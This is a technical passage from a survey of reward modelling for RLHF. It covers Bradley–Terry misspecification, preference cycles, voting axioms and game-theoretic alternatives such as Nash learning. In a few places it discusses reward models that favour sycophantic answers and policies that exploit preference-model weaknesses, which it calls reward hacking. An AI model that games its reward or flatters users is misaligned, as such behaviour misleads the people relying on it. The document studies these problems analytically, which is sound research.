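Shapira and colleagues check the chain from a to c to d. Its log odds add up to −3.17, but the log odds of a over d are −1.94. The mismatch is much larger for the chain from b to c to d, where the sum is −3.42. That sum implies that only 3% of people prefer b to d, but 98% do. Most people prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. No increasing link function can reproduce this cycle, because it would always have the majority prefer the option with the higher score.

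In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among chosen responses to its frequency among rejected ones. Suppose A makes up 30% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones, while B makes up 10% and 20%. The odds that A beats B are 0.3 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.1, or 6 to 1, which equals A's frequency ratio of 3 divided by B's ratio of ½. Conversely, whenever the model holds, some dataset with independent draws of this kind has the same choice probabilities.

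A developer can meet the independence condition by taking chosen responses from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model. The fit is then exact whether or not anyone likes the strong model's answers, because the score measures only which of the two models was more likely to have written a response. Editing a rejected response to produce the chosen one makes the two dependent, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a warning sign. They concede that independence is hard to test in long texts.

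### Where the scores settle

Let n_ij be the number of times people compare responses i and j, and p_ij the share who choose i. The total loss is

−Σ n_ij [p_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + p_ji log σ(r_j − r_i)]

summed over pairs. Its slope with respect to r_i is

Σ_j n_ij [σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij]

At the minimum every slope is zero, so for each response

Σ_j n_ij σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j n_ij p_ij

As with tournament ratings, the wins the model predicts for each response (left) equal the wins it actually has (right). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity back to Zermelo, who assumed that the model was true, though the derivation doesn't need that assumption. The predictions match the data on every pair if the model is true; otherwise, the errors on different pairs cancel in each response's total.

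For example, people prefer response d to response a 87% of the time, to b 2% and to c 94%. Weighted by how often each pair comes up, d's win rate is 42%. The fitted model matches this average, but it predicts 50%, 42% and 40% for the three pairs, which is off by 38 to 55 points.

Pukdee and colleagues express the same result using KL divergence. Apart from a constant, the loss is proportional to the divergence between the true choice probability and the predicted one, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities, and which model is closest depends on the mix of pairs.

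The fitted scores of a, b, c and d are −0.27, 0.02, 0.15 and −0.28. Shapira and colleagues measure the bias towards agreement by the average log odds of an agreeing response over a correcting one, which is +0.316 here. They prove that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, this number equals the average reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. In this example the difference is −0.066, which has the opposite sign.

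The discrepancy comes from the single 98% result. It has a large effect on an average of log odds but a limited effect on an average win rate, because no win rate can exceed 100%. The loss matches win rates, and agreeing responses win only 48.4% of their comparisons with correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive bias still guarantees a positive gap if the bias is large enough relative to the model's errors. In this example those errors average 17 points, and the theorem would require a bias of nearly 9.

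### The pairs affect the answer

Suppose people compared all six pairs equally often, with the same preferences.

| Pairs collected | a | b | c | d | Agreeing minus correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the starting model writes them | −0.27 | 0.02 | 0.15 | −0.28 | −0.07 |
| All equally often | −0.49 | 0.36 | −0.22 | 0.35 | +0.30 |

Response d goes from last place to nearly first. The last column, which weights each response by how often the starting model writes it, also changes sign. According to Shapira and colleagues, this sign determines whether light policy training makes the model more or less sycophantic. One dataset would therefore make the model less sycophantic and the other more, even though people's preferences are the same in both.

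The scores can depend on which pairs people compare. Suppose 70% of people prefer response X to Y, 70% prefer Y to Z and 70% prefer Z to X. If people compare each pair equally often, all three responses get the same score. If nobody compares X with Z, the scores for X, Y and Z are 0.85, 0 and −0.85, and the model predicts that 84% of people prefer X to Z, when only 30% do. Leaving out a different pair changes which response scores highest.

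None of this happens when the Bradley–Terry model is true. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the estimation error for that case. One part of the bound treats the comparisons as a network of electrical resistors. The less resistance between two items, the more accurately the data determine their score difference. A poor choice of pairs makes the estimates less precise, but more data can make up for it.

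More data doesn't remove the error that comes from fitting the wrong model. Pukdee and colleagues simulated 16 items under two sets of preferences, one that follows the Bradley–Terry model and one that doesn't but has the same closest Bradley–Terry fit. With about 131,000 comparisons, training recovered the scores about equally well in both cases, but the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 points for the first set and 6.6 points for the second.

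### One score for people who disagree

Choices can fail the test even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a poem, and the chatbot can be frank, gentle or flattering. Sixty percent of annotators rank frank first, gentle second and flattering last. The other 40% rank gentle first, flattering second and frank last.

| Response | Against frank | Against gentle | Against flattering | Average | Fitted score |
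|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Flattering | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The frank response would win a vote against either of the others, but the gentle one gets the highest score. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer the gentle response to the frank one, but only 40% do.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains the result in terms of "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instruction they received. For example, Anthropic's public preference data combine one set in which raters looked for helpfulness with another in which they looked for harmlessness, and the input to a model trained on both doesn't include which instruction applied.

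They prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs equally likely to be compared, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. At the optimum, each response's predicted win rate equals its real one. Against a fixed set of opponents, the predicted win rate rises with the response's score, so a response with a higher real win rate has a higher score. This works only if all the responses face the same mix of opponents.

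The Borda count is a reasonable choice. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favoring responses that most people find acceptable over those with strong support from a narrower majority. In the example, the gentle response is nobody's last choice, which may suit a chatbot that everyone uses. Critics object that the Borda count rewards blandness. A developer who uses the loss is in effect choosing the Borda count, probably without having considered this disagreement.

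The loss can miss how much people care about an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of value when an answer covers the grants and 20% gain ten. Covering the grants gains users 1.2 points on average, but they vote four to one against it, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 lower than one that leaves the grants out.

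A model fitted by least squares to accurate reports of value would learn the average value. Comparisons can't supply that average because, as Halpern and colleagues note, two populations can have identical win rates and different average values unless the link function is a straight line. For example, if everyone values A one point more than B, A gets 73% of the votes under the logistic curve. If half the people are indifferent and the other half value A 3.2 points more, A also gets 73%, but the average gap is 1.6 points instead of 1.

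They also report a worst-case result for values between 0 and 1 and annotators who choose by a logistic curve of slope η. A larger η means more consistent annotators, whose votes show less about how much they care. When η is large, the best response can be worth about η times as much as the one with the highest Bradley–Terry score, or possibly more. No method that uses one comparison from each annotator can guarantee a ratio below about η/2.

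Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the poem example, suppose the 60% who like frankness claim to prefer flattery to gentle criticism. The averages become 60% for frank, 50% for flattering and 40% for gentle, so their favorite comes first.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce several votes on a pair to the majority's choice before training. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in head-to-head majority votes. In this example, the frank response would come first, whereas keeping the vote shares would put a different response first.

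Adding near-copies of a response can change which response ranks first, even when annotators see only two responses at a time. Suppose the dataset contains several rewordings of the gentle response, and people are evenly split between any two of them. The frank response still beats every alternative 60% of the time. With one gentle version, that version wins 70% of its comparisons on average. With four, each wins only 58%, because most of its opponents are its own copies, and the frank response ranks first with 60%.

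The same thing happens when people rate AI agents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports that Elo's prediction error can rise very quickly as near-copies of an agent join the pool. For reward models, Halpern and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to responses similar to many others and provably keeps the scores stable when near-copies appear. The method requires the developer to choose how to measure similarity between two texts.

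### Which voting axioms the fit satisfies

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, evaluates voting rules by axioms. The weakest common axiom is unanimity, or Pareto optimality, which requires A to rank above B if everyone prefers A to B. The Bradley–Terry loss satisfies it when every response has its own free score and all pairs are equally likely to be compared. Under these conditions, the loss ranks responses by average win rate, and A's is higher than B's because anyone who prefers B to some third response must also prefer A to it.

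A stronger axiom is pairwise majority consistency, which says that if the majority votes form a consistent order, the scores should follow it. The poem example violates both this axiom and Condorcet consistency, which requires a response that beats every other in a head-to-head vote to come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces both failures to the Borda count and adds that collecting views from a wider range of people doesn't fix them by itself.

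Reward models can't set each response's score independently, so a trained model can score B above A even when everyone prefers A. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows this for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. The result covers all strictly convex losses that favor giving the preferred response a higher score, so switching to the probit loss wouldn't rule this out.

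*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a one-annotator example. The annotator values accuracy at 0.5 per unit and warmth at 1. Response a has one unit of accuracy, b has nothing, and c has 0.1 units of warmth and −0.1 of accuracy, so the annotator ranks them a, c, b from best to worst. If the squares of the reward's two weights must add up to 1, the best-fitting weights are about 1.00 for accuracy and 0.06 for warmth, which put c below b. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in accuracy, so minimizing the loss puts nearly all the weight on accuracy. With several annotators, no explicit limit is necessary, because when they disagree the loss penalizes large score differences, which has much the same effect.

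Unanimity can fail even with more flexible rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights. Their proofs use worst cases that place responses where the reward can't fit them, and a large language model's features might rarely produce such cases.

Large groups of human raters also rarely agree fully, so Hollender and Kraiczy apply the axiom mainly to written principles, treating each one as a voter. A violation then means that a response can be more helpful, honest and harmless than another and still get a lower reward.

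Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, weighted-sum rewards satisfy unanimity if the comparisons point in every direction of the feature space equally often and all span the same distance. These rewards can still violate majority consistency. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the loss with a linear program, which searches for weights that meet a list of constraints. Every solution of the paper's second program satisfies unanimity and both majority axioms. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them, but never a unanimous one.

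### Does the model still rank well?

None of this would matter much if real preferences were nearly additive, or if the fitted order were right anyway. Pukdee and colleagues recently trained reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from one of four datasets, using fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested all the models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly. The one trained on SHP, another general dataset, reached 78%, and two trained on datasets focused strongly on safety reached 74% and 75%.

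We can learn little about misspecification from these numbers, because the test labels came from another reward model. That model gives every response a single score, so its labels can't contain cyclic preferences or disagreements between groups of people. Human labels are harder to predict, and the Bradley–Terry models that Fang and colleagues trained correctly ranked only about 60% of the pairs in one human-labeled set.

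InstructGPT's reward model predicted its labelers' choices about as often as the labelers agreed with one another, but the highest accuracy possible may be above that rate. If every pair split people in the same proportion, an agreement rate of 73% would mean that 84% of people chose the majority's answer on each pair, and a model that always picked that answer would match 84% of the labels. If people were instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, a model that always picked the majority's answer would match only 73%. InstructGPT's reward model may therefore have agreed with the majority on nearly every pair, or it may have missed the majority's choice on a substantial share of them.

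The examples in this section show how little accuracy can reveal. In the poem example, the fitted order agrees with 67% of individual votes, compared with 73% for the majority order. An accuracy of 67% would not seem alarming, yet the fitted order puts the wrong response on top. In the sycophancy example, the fitted order matches 60% of votes, the best possible ranking matches 62%, and a model that could predict each pair separately would match 71%. The loss therefore accounts for only two points of the 11-point shortfall, and the rest comes from using a single ranking.

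That is a fair defense of the loss if the aim is to rank typical pairs. The defense is weaker for policy training, which pushes toward the highest scores and depends on their sizes. A model can also be accurate on average and wrong on a particular kind of prompt. Shapira and colleagues tested three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, responses that agreed with the user had a higher average score than those that corrected the mistake. Some of the gap may be due to style, because the researchers used different instructions to generate the two groups of responses. The gap also isn't evidence of misspecification, because the annotators may have shared the bias.

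Direct evidence would require many votes on several responses to the same prompt. Collecting 100 votes on each of the six pairs among four responses, for 50 prompts, would take 30,000 votes, about half the number of comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020. The sampling error on each pair would be at most five percentage points, small enough to detect a failure like the one in the sycophancy example but not a mild departure from additivity.

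## What do models without a fixed curve or a single score offer?

Papers use "nonparametric" for three different ways of dropping some of the Bradley–Terry assumptions. One is to let the score depend on the text in any way, which a neural reward model already does, whatever its loss. Another is to keep one score per response but learn the link function from the data, assuming only that a larger score difference never lowers the chance of winning. The most radical is to drop the scores and model the choice probabilities directly.

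### Learning the curve from the votes

A model can set P(A preferred to B) = F(r_A − r_B) and learn the curve F from the data. F must not fall as the difference grows, and F(−t) must equal 1 − F(t), since one of the two responses has to win. The logistic curve, the normal curve and the 2017 curve with the 10% error term all meet these conditions. A learned curve could therefore level off at 95% if careless answers produced that pattern in the data, without anyone fixing the error rate in advance.

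One can estimate the curve and the scores by alternating between them. The first scores come from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Isotonic regression then finds the curve that best fits the votes without dipping as the score difference grows. For example, if the higher-scoring response wins 60%, 72%, 68% and 85% of the votes at differences of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, with equal numbers of votes at each, the least-squares curve passes through 60%, 70%, 70% and 85%. One then holds the curve fixed, adjusts the scores to make the votes more probable, and repeats both steps. The flat stretches give a neural network no gradient to learn from, so a reward model would need a smooth version, such as a weighted average of logistic curves of different widths. The result can also depend on the starting scores, because the joint problem isn't convex.

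The votes can't determine the scores' zero point or unit, however many there are. As before, adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the curve is no longer fixed, doubling every score and stretching the curve to match also leaves them unchanged. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, settle both by convention, requiring the scores to add up to zero and none to exceed 1 in absolute value.

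If a prompt has many closely spaced responses, the votes determine the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Two responses are not enough, because the network can adjust the gap between them until any curve gives the observed share of votes. With three, an unknown curve can fit a case where A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 61% of the time, whereas Bradley–Terry requires 69% for A against C. In the extreme case, the better response wins 90% of the time however much better it is. The curve is then a step, and the votes determine the order of the responses but not the gaps. Training with a KL penalty needs the gaps, so somebody would still have to choose them.

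Preferences among four responses can show that no curve works. If people prefer response 1 to response 2 more strongly than response 3 to response 4, then r₁ − r₂ is larger than r₃ − r₄. It follows that r₁ − r₃ is larger than r₂ − r₄, so people must also prefer 1 to 3 more strongly than 2 to 4. Shah and colleagues give an example that breaks this rule, in which buyers choose among cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometers on a liter of fuel. A buyer always takes a car that goes at least 10 kilometers further, and otherwise decides mainly by comfort, with some randomness.

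| Pair | Chance that the first car wins |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 75% |
| 3 and 4 | 62.5% |
| 1 and 3 | 87.5% |
| 2 and 4 | 100% |

Every buyer's behavior here is sensible and the cars have a clear order, but the choices depend on two considerations and a single score can't represent both. Shah and colleagues prove that for some choice patterns with a clear order, every model of the form F(r_A − r_B) has an average squared error above a fixed floor, which doesn't shrink as the number of items grows.

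### Stochastic transitivity

Stochastic transitivity conditions assume an order among the options without assigning them scores. Suppose people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least half the time. The moderate form requires the percentage of the time they choose A over C to be at least the smaller of the other two percentages, and the strong form requires it to be at least the larger.

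| Example | A over B | B over C | A over C | Strictest form it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, equal gaps | 60% | 60% | 69% | Strong |
| An almost flat curve | 60% | 60% | 61% | Strong |
| The provocative joke and two safe ones | 63% | 92% | 74% | Moderate |
| A weak preference for A over C | 70% | 70% | 55% | Weak |
| A cycle | 70% | 70% | 30% | None |

Bradley–Terry and the plain probit model always satisfy the strong form. If r_A is at least r_B, then r_A − r_C is at least r_B − r_C for any third response C. Because the curve is increasing, A is then at least as likely to beat C as B is. Thurstone's general model can violate the strong form because it gives each response its own standard deviation, as with the jokes.

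Shah and colleagues cite experiments on human choice, dating back to 1959, in which the usual curves fit badly. In one from 1997, Ballinger and colleagues rejected every curve they tried, while strong transitivity usually held. Strong transitivity may hold less often for text, because near-copies break it just as they break Bradley–Terry. In the example of the two sea poems, it would also require at least 95% of people to prefer the corrected version to the dog poem.

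Shah and colleagues ask how accurately one can estimate all the choice probabilities among n items from one vote on each pair. They measure accuracy by the squared error, averaged over the n² entries of the probability table.

| Assumption | Smallest error any method can guarantee | Error of methods that run fast |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry or probit is true | About 1/n | About 1/n |
| Strong transitivity | Between 1/n and (log n)²/n | About 1/√n |
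| Moderate or weak transitivity | Almost as large as with no assumption | – |

The strong condition allows far more patterns than any single curve, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the method that achieves the low error looks for the best-fitting table under every possible order of the items, and 20 items have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Shah and colleagues suspected that no shortcut exists for this method. A fast alternative breaks the table of votes into simple patterns and discards the weak ones, but its error is about 1/√n rather than 1/n. For 10,000 items, that is 0.01 rather than 0.0001, leaving out constant factors. Shah and colleagues also found a method that is accurate when every pair is clearly lopsided, but it was too slow to include in their simulations.

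In those simulations, a probit fit did well on data generated by Bradley–Terry, consistent with evidence that the two curves are hard to tell apart. When the better item in every pair had a 90% chance of winning, the probit fit's error stopped shrinking as items were added, while the error of the pattern-discarding method kept falling.

Preference datasets usually have too few votes for these guarantees to be useful for reward models. If people compare only a fraction p of the pairs, the errors in the table grow by a factor of 1/p, or 1/√p for the fast method. The first row then becomes 1/(pn), where pn is roughly the number of comparisons per item. That number is typically one in a preference dataset, so the bound guarantees nothing. The same is true of Bradley–Terry with a separately fitted score for each response. A reward model avoids this problem by sharing its weights across texts,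 which a table of probabilities can't do.

### Networks that read both responses

A neural network can also predict preferences without scoring each response separately. It takes the prompt and two responses together and returns the probability that a person prefers the first. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) built such a preference model at Google DeepMind in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They prompted a language model as an expert rater of summaries, gave it a text with two summaries, and asked which was better. The logistic function turned one of the model's outputs into a probability, and the training loss was −log P(chosen preferred to rejected).

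The logistic function in this model adds no assumption about people, because any probability is the logistic function of its own log odds. The network can therefore return any probability for each pair. Bradley–Terry restricts the log odds to a difference between two scores.

Without that restriction, the best possible prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first response, whichever other pairs are in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that the best Bradley–Terry scores do depend on the other pairs whenever people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. They add that a preference model trained on limited data will still be more accurate on the kinds of pairs most common in that data.

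They compared the two designs on the summarization data from Stiennon and colleagues, using 92,820 training comparisons and networks of 3 billion parameters. On a test set of high-confidence judgments, the preference model's accuracy peaked at about 78% and the reward model's at about 76%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the more flexible preference model did not generalize worse.

Reading pairs has two drawbacks. The answer can depend on which response comes first, so the probabilities for the two orders may not add up to 100%. It also takes many readings to compare a large set, since 16 responses form 120 pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both with what they call the general preference model. The network reads each response once and returns a short list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers per response, the log odds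 that people prefer A to B are

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B flips the formula's sign, so the two probabilities always add up to 100%. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is Bradley–Terry. Cycles become possible when both numbers vary. For example, if the pairs for X, Y and Z are arrows of length 1 pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, the formula gives the sine of the angle from one arrow to the next, which is 0.87. X then beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 70% of the time. With more numbers per response, the model adds up several such terms, each with a weight that depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough numbers, the model can reproduce any table of log odds.

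Statisticians have developed a similar idea for players and teams. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) assumes that a few underlying patterns approximately explain the whole table of probabilities and gives error bounds for the estimates.

Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average score rose from 74.9 for Bradley–Terry to 82.3 for the best version of their model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 90.6 to 91.9, with gains on chat and small losses on safety and reasoning. Cyclic preferences can't explain these gains, because each RewardBench task has one chosen and one rejected response, so a single score could in principle get every task right. The extra numbers may make the network easier to train, especially a small one.

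They also built four small test sets, of 216 to 363 examples, in which preferences do form cycles. They took responses that annotators had rated on several qualities and let a different quality decide the winner of each pair, for instance honesty for A against B and helpfulness for B against C. Their model got 100% of the comparisons right, and Bradley–Terry got between 50% and 63%. A single score ranks the responses, so it can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. That limits its accuracy to 67% when all three count, and Bradley–Terry came close to the limit on three of the sets, although the abstract likens its results to random guessing. The test shows that the new model can represent cycles, but it doesn't measure how often people's preferences contain them.

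### Training a policy as a game

Without scores, there is no reward to maximize. Munos and colleagues replace it with a game between two policies. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response. The goal is the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible:

π* = the policy π that maximizes [the minimum over rivals π′ of P(π preferred to π′)]

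Either player could copy the other and win half the time, so neither can guarantee more than that. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. When both players use that policy, neither gains by switching, so they are at a Nash equilibrium.

In the cycle of X, Y and Z, a policy that always gives X loses 70% of the time to one that always gives Z. A policy that gives each a third of the time wins ⅓ × 50% + ⅓ × 70% + ⅓ × 30% = 50% against any of them. In the poem feedback example, the frank response beats the gentle and the flattering ones 60% of the time, so the game's solution is always to be frank, whereas the Bradley–Terry scores favored the gentle response. Adding reworded copies of the gentle response doesn't change the solution, because the frank one still beats each of them.

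In the sycophancy example, the game's solution is a policy that writes b 42% of the time, c 45%, d 13% and a never. It wins half the time against b, c or d and 59% of the time against a. Responses that agree with the user's false belief fall from 60% of the starting model's output to 42%. Whether the fitted Bradley–Terry scores favored these responses depended on the mix of pairs, whereas the game's solution depends only on people's preferences. Those preferences can still be wrong, and the solution doesn't account for how much people care. It would leave Pell Grants out of the admissions chatbot's answers, as the reward model did, because 80% of users prefer that.

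The game and reward maximization can favor different policies even when Bradley–Terry is exactly true. Munos and colleagues take three responses with strengths 1, 9 and 2, and consider only policies that give the first response twice as often as the second. The policy with the highest average score (log strength) gives the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, for an average of 0.73, while the third response scores 0.69. But people would prefer the third response to that policy's output 50.5% of the time. A rare response with a very high score raises the average a lot but can win only the comparisons in which it appears.

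Another of their examples is less convincing. They imagine three groups of people, each about a third of the population, whose preferences together form a cycle. A tiny change in the groups' sizes switches the top-scoring response, so a policy that maximizes the score jumps from always giving one response to always giving another. The game's solution still gives each response about a third of the time. However, developers train with a KL penalty, which would keep the policy near the reference in either case because the three scores are nearly equal.

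Munos and colleagues add the same penalty to the game, which then has exactly one equilibrium. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a prompt and sample a response y from the current policy.
2. Sample a second response y′ from an opponent.
3. Ask the preference model for the probability that people prefer y to y′.
4. Make y more likely or less likely, in proportion to P(y preferred to y′) − ½ − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

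The last step resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, with a win rate in place of a fixed score. The choice of opponent matters most. A policy that plays against itself can go from mostly giving X to giving Z, then Y, then X again. The average of all its past versions approaches the solution, but the latest version may not. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, point out that using the average requires storing and running many copies of a language model.

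In their Nash-MD method, Munos and colleagues use an opponent partway between the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that, for a small table of responses, the latest policy converges to the solution of the penalized game. After T exact steps, the KL divergence between the solution and the policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)), where β is the size of the penalty. This bound is loose when β is small. At β = 0.008, the value they used for language models, it is still about 12.5 after 10,000 steps.

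Wang and colleagues seek to solve the game without a penalty. They solve the penalized game, make its solution the new reference policy, and repeat, and they prove that the sequence converges. This removes the distortion the penalty causes, but the policy is no longer kept near text on which the preference model is reliable.

### Results on language models

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarization. They trained every policy for 10,000 steps and had PaLM 2 compare about 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 points. The table shows results for different opponents, where a weight of 0 means the policy played against itself and a weight of 1 means it always played against the starting model.

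| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Ordinary RLHF beat the starting model 99.0% of the time. The policy trained only to beat the starting model did worst, even against that model. Munos and colleagues suspect it exploited weaknesses in the preference model. A modest weight worked best, but the result fell from 59.8% to 51.9% and rose again to 56.1% between neighboring settings. These changes exceed the margin of error, so differences between training runs probably matter as much as the setting. The RLHF policy also learned from a different network, with a separately tuned penalty. Munos and colleagues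 say they meant to show that the method could work, not that it was better.

IPO offers a simpler way to reach the same solution when it is applied to pairs that the policy generates during training. Calandriello and colleagues prove that its minimum is then the equilibrium of the penalized game, and that its average update is the same as in self-play. The summarizer that beat DPO's 61% of the time was therefore also trained toward this equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends the convergence proofs from policies stored as tables to policies with shared parameters. Its analysis also suggests that plain self-play can be unstable, and it adds a term that steadies the updates.

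Zhang and colleagues used their general preference model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with two self-play methods. SPPO rewards a response for its average win rate against the policy's other responses, while their own method, GPO, uses its average log odds. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, before and after adjusting for the judge's bias towards long answers.

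| Size of preference model and method | Win rate, Bradley–Terry | Win rate, general model | Adjusted, Bradley–Terry | Adjusted, general model | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 42.1 | 45.6 | 40.0 | 36.1 | 17% |
| 2 billion, GPO | 44.2 | 48.3 | 42.2 | 37.7 | 20% |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 40.9 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 22% |
| 8 billion, GPO | 38.6 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 39.0 | 65% |

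The general model won every raw comparison but lost every adjusted one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may favor answers that cover several aspects of a request. It may just as well have learned to favor length. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the policy with the 65% longer answers scored 7.54 out of 10, below the Bradley–Terry version (8.26) and the starting model (8.03).

### Why most developers still use scores

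Scores save a lot of computation. Finding the best of 500 responses takes 500 readings with a reward model and up to 124,750 with a network that reads pairs. If a training method samples eight responses to each prompt and compares them all, the 28 pairs contain 56 responses to read instead of eight, so judging takes about seven times as much computation. Nash-MD also has to generate an opponent's response for each of the policy's own, and it runs both the current and the starting model to choose every word of it. The general preference model avoids the extra computation of reading pairs but not that of generating opponents.

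Scores also make training easier to monitor. A policy's average win rate against itself is 50% by definition, whether the policy is improving or getting worse. With a fixed reward model, a developer can see the score rise, although a rising score may also be a sign of reward hacking.

Sparse data also favor scores. Most datasets have only one pair per prompt, and scores can always fit a single pair, so any advantage of a more flexible preference model has to come from how it generalizes to new text. The additive rule also predicts the preference for every pair that nobody has compared, which is useful when preferences are nearly additive. Theorists have another reason to favor scores, since most of their work assumes a link function, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says often simplifies the derivations.

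The case for score-free models usually starts from cycles in majority preferences, which can arise even when each person is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example in which one rater ranks three responses Z, X, Y, another Y, Z, X, and a third X, Y, Z, so that two out of three prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. It is uncertain how common such cycles are. If a large crowd ranked three responses completely at random, the majorities would form a cycle about 9% of the time, but the votes would also split almost evenly, so a single score would lose little.

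In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open language models compare pairs of items from sets of 50. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers fitted an increasing curve of unknown shape to each model's choices and simulated the violations of strong transitivity that noise alone would produce. The real violations were significantly larger in nearly every case, and they remained when the wording and the order of the options were fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

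Violations appeared even for city populations, where a correct order exists, so they can occur without a conflict of values. The violations matter for reward models because developers now get many of their labels from language models. Chawla and colleagues explain them with a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and share of random answers. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single set of scores. When they fitted it to existing human judgments of the runaway-car dilemmas, it used the equivalent of 2.6 separate orderings. People with different orderings can produce cycles when their choices are combined, but they don't always.

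Wang and colleagues describe non-transitive preferences as prevalent across diverse populations, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) extends the general preference model by separating the transitive part of people's preferences from the cyclic part. Such models can also be useful for preferences without cycles, like those in the poem and car examples, which break the additive rule. To check for these failures, a developer could take the 30,000 votes that would test the Bradley–Terry model, fit a preference model to them as well, and compare the two models on votes held back from training.
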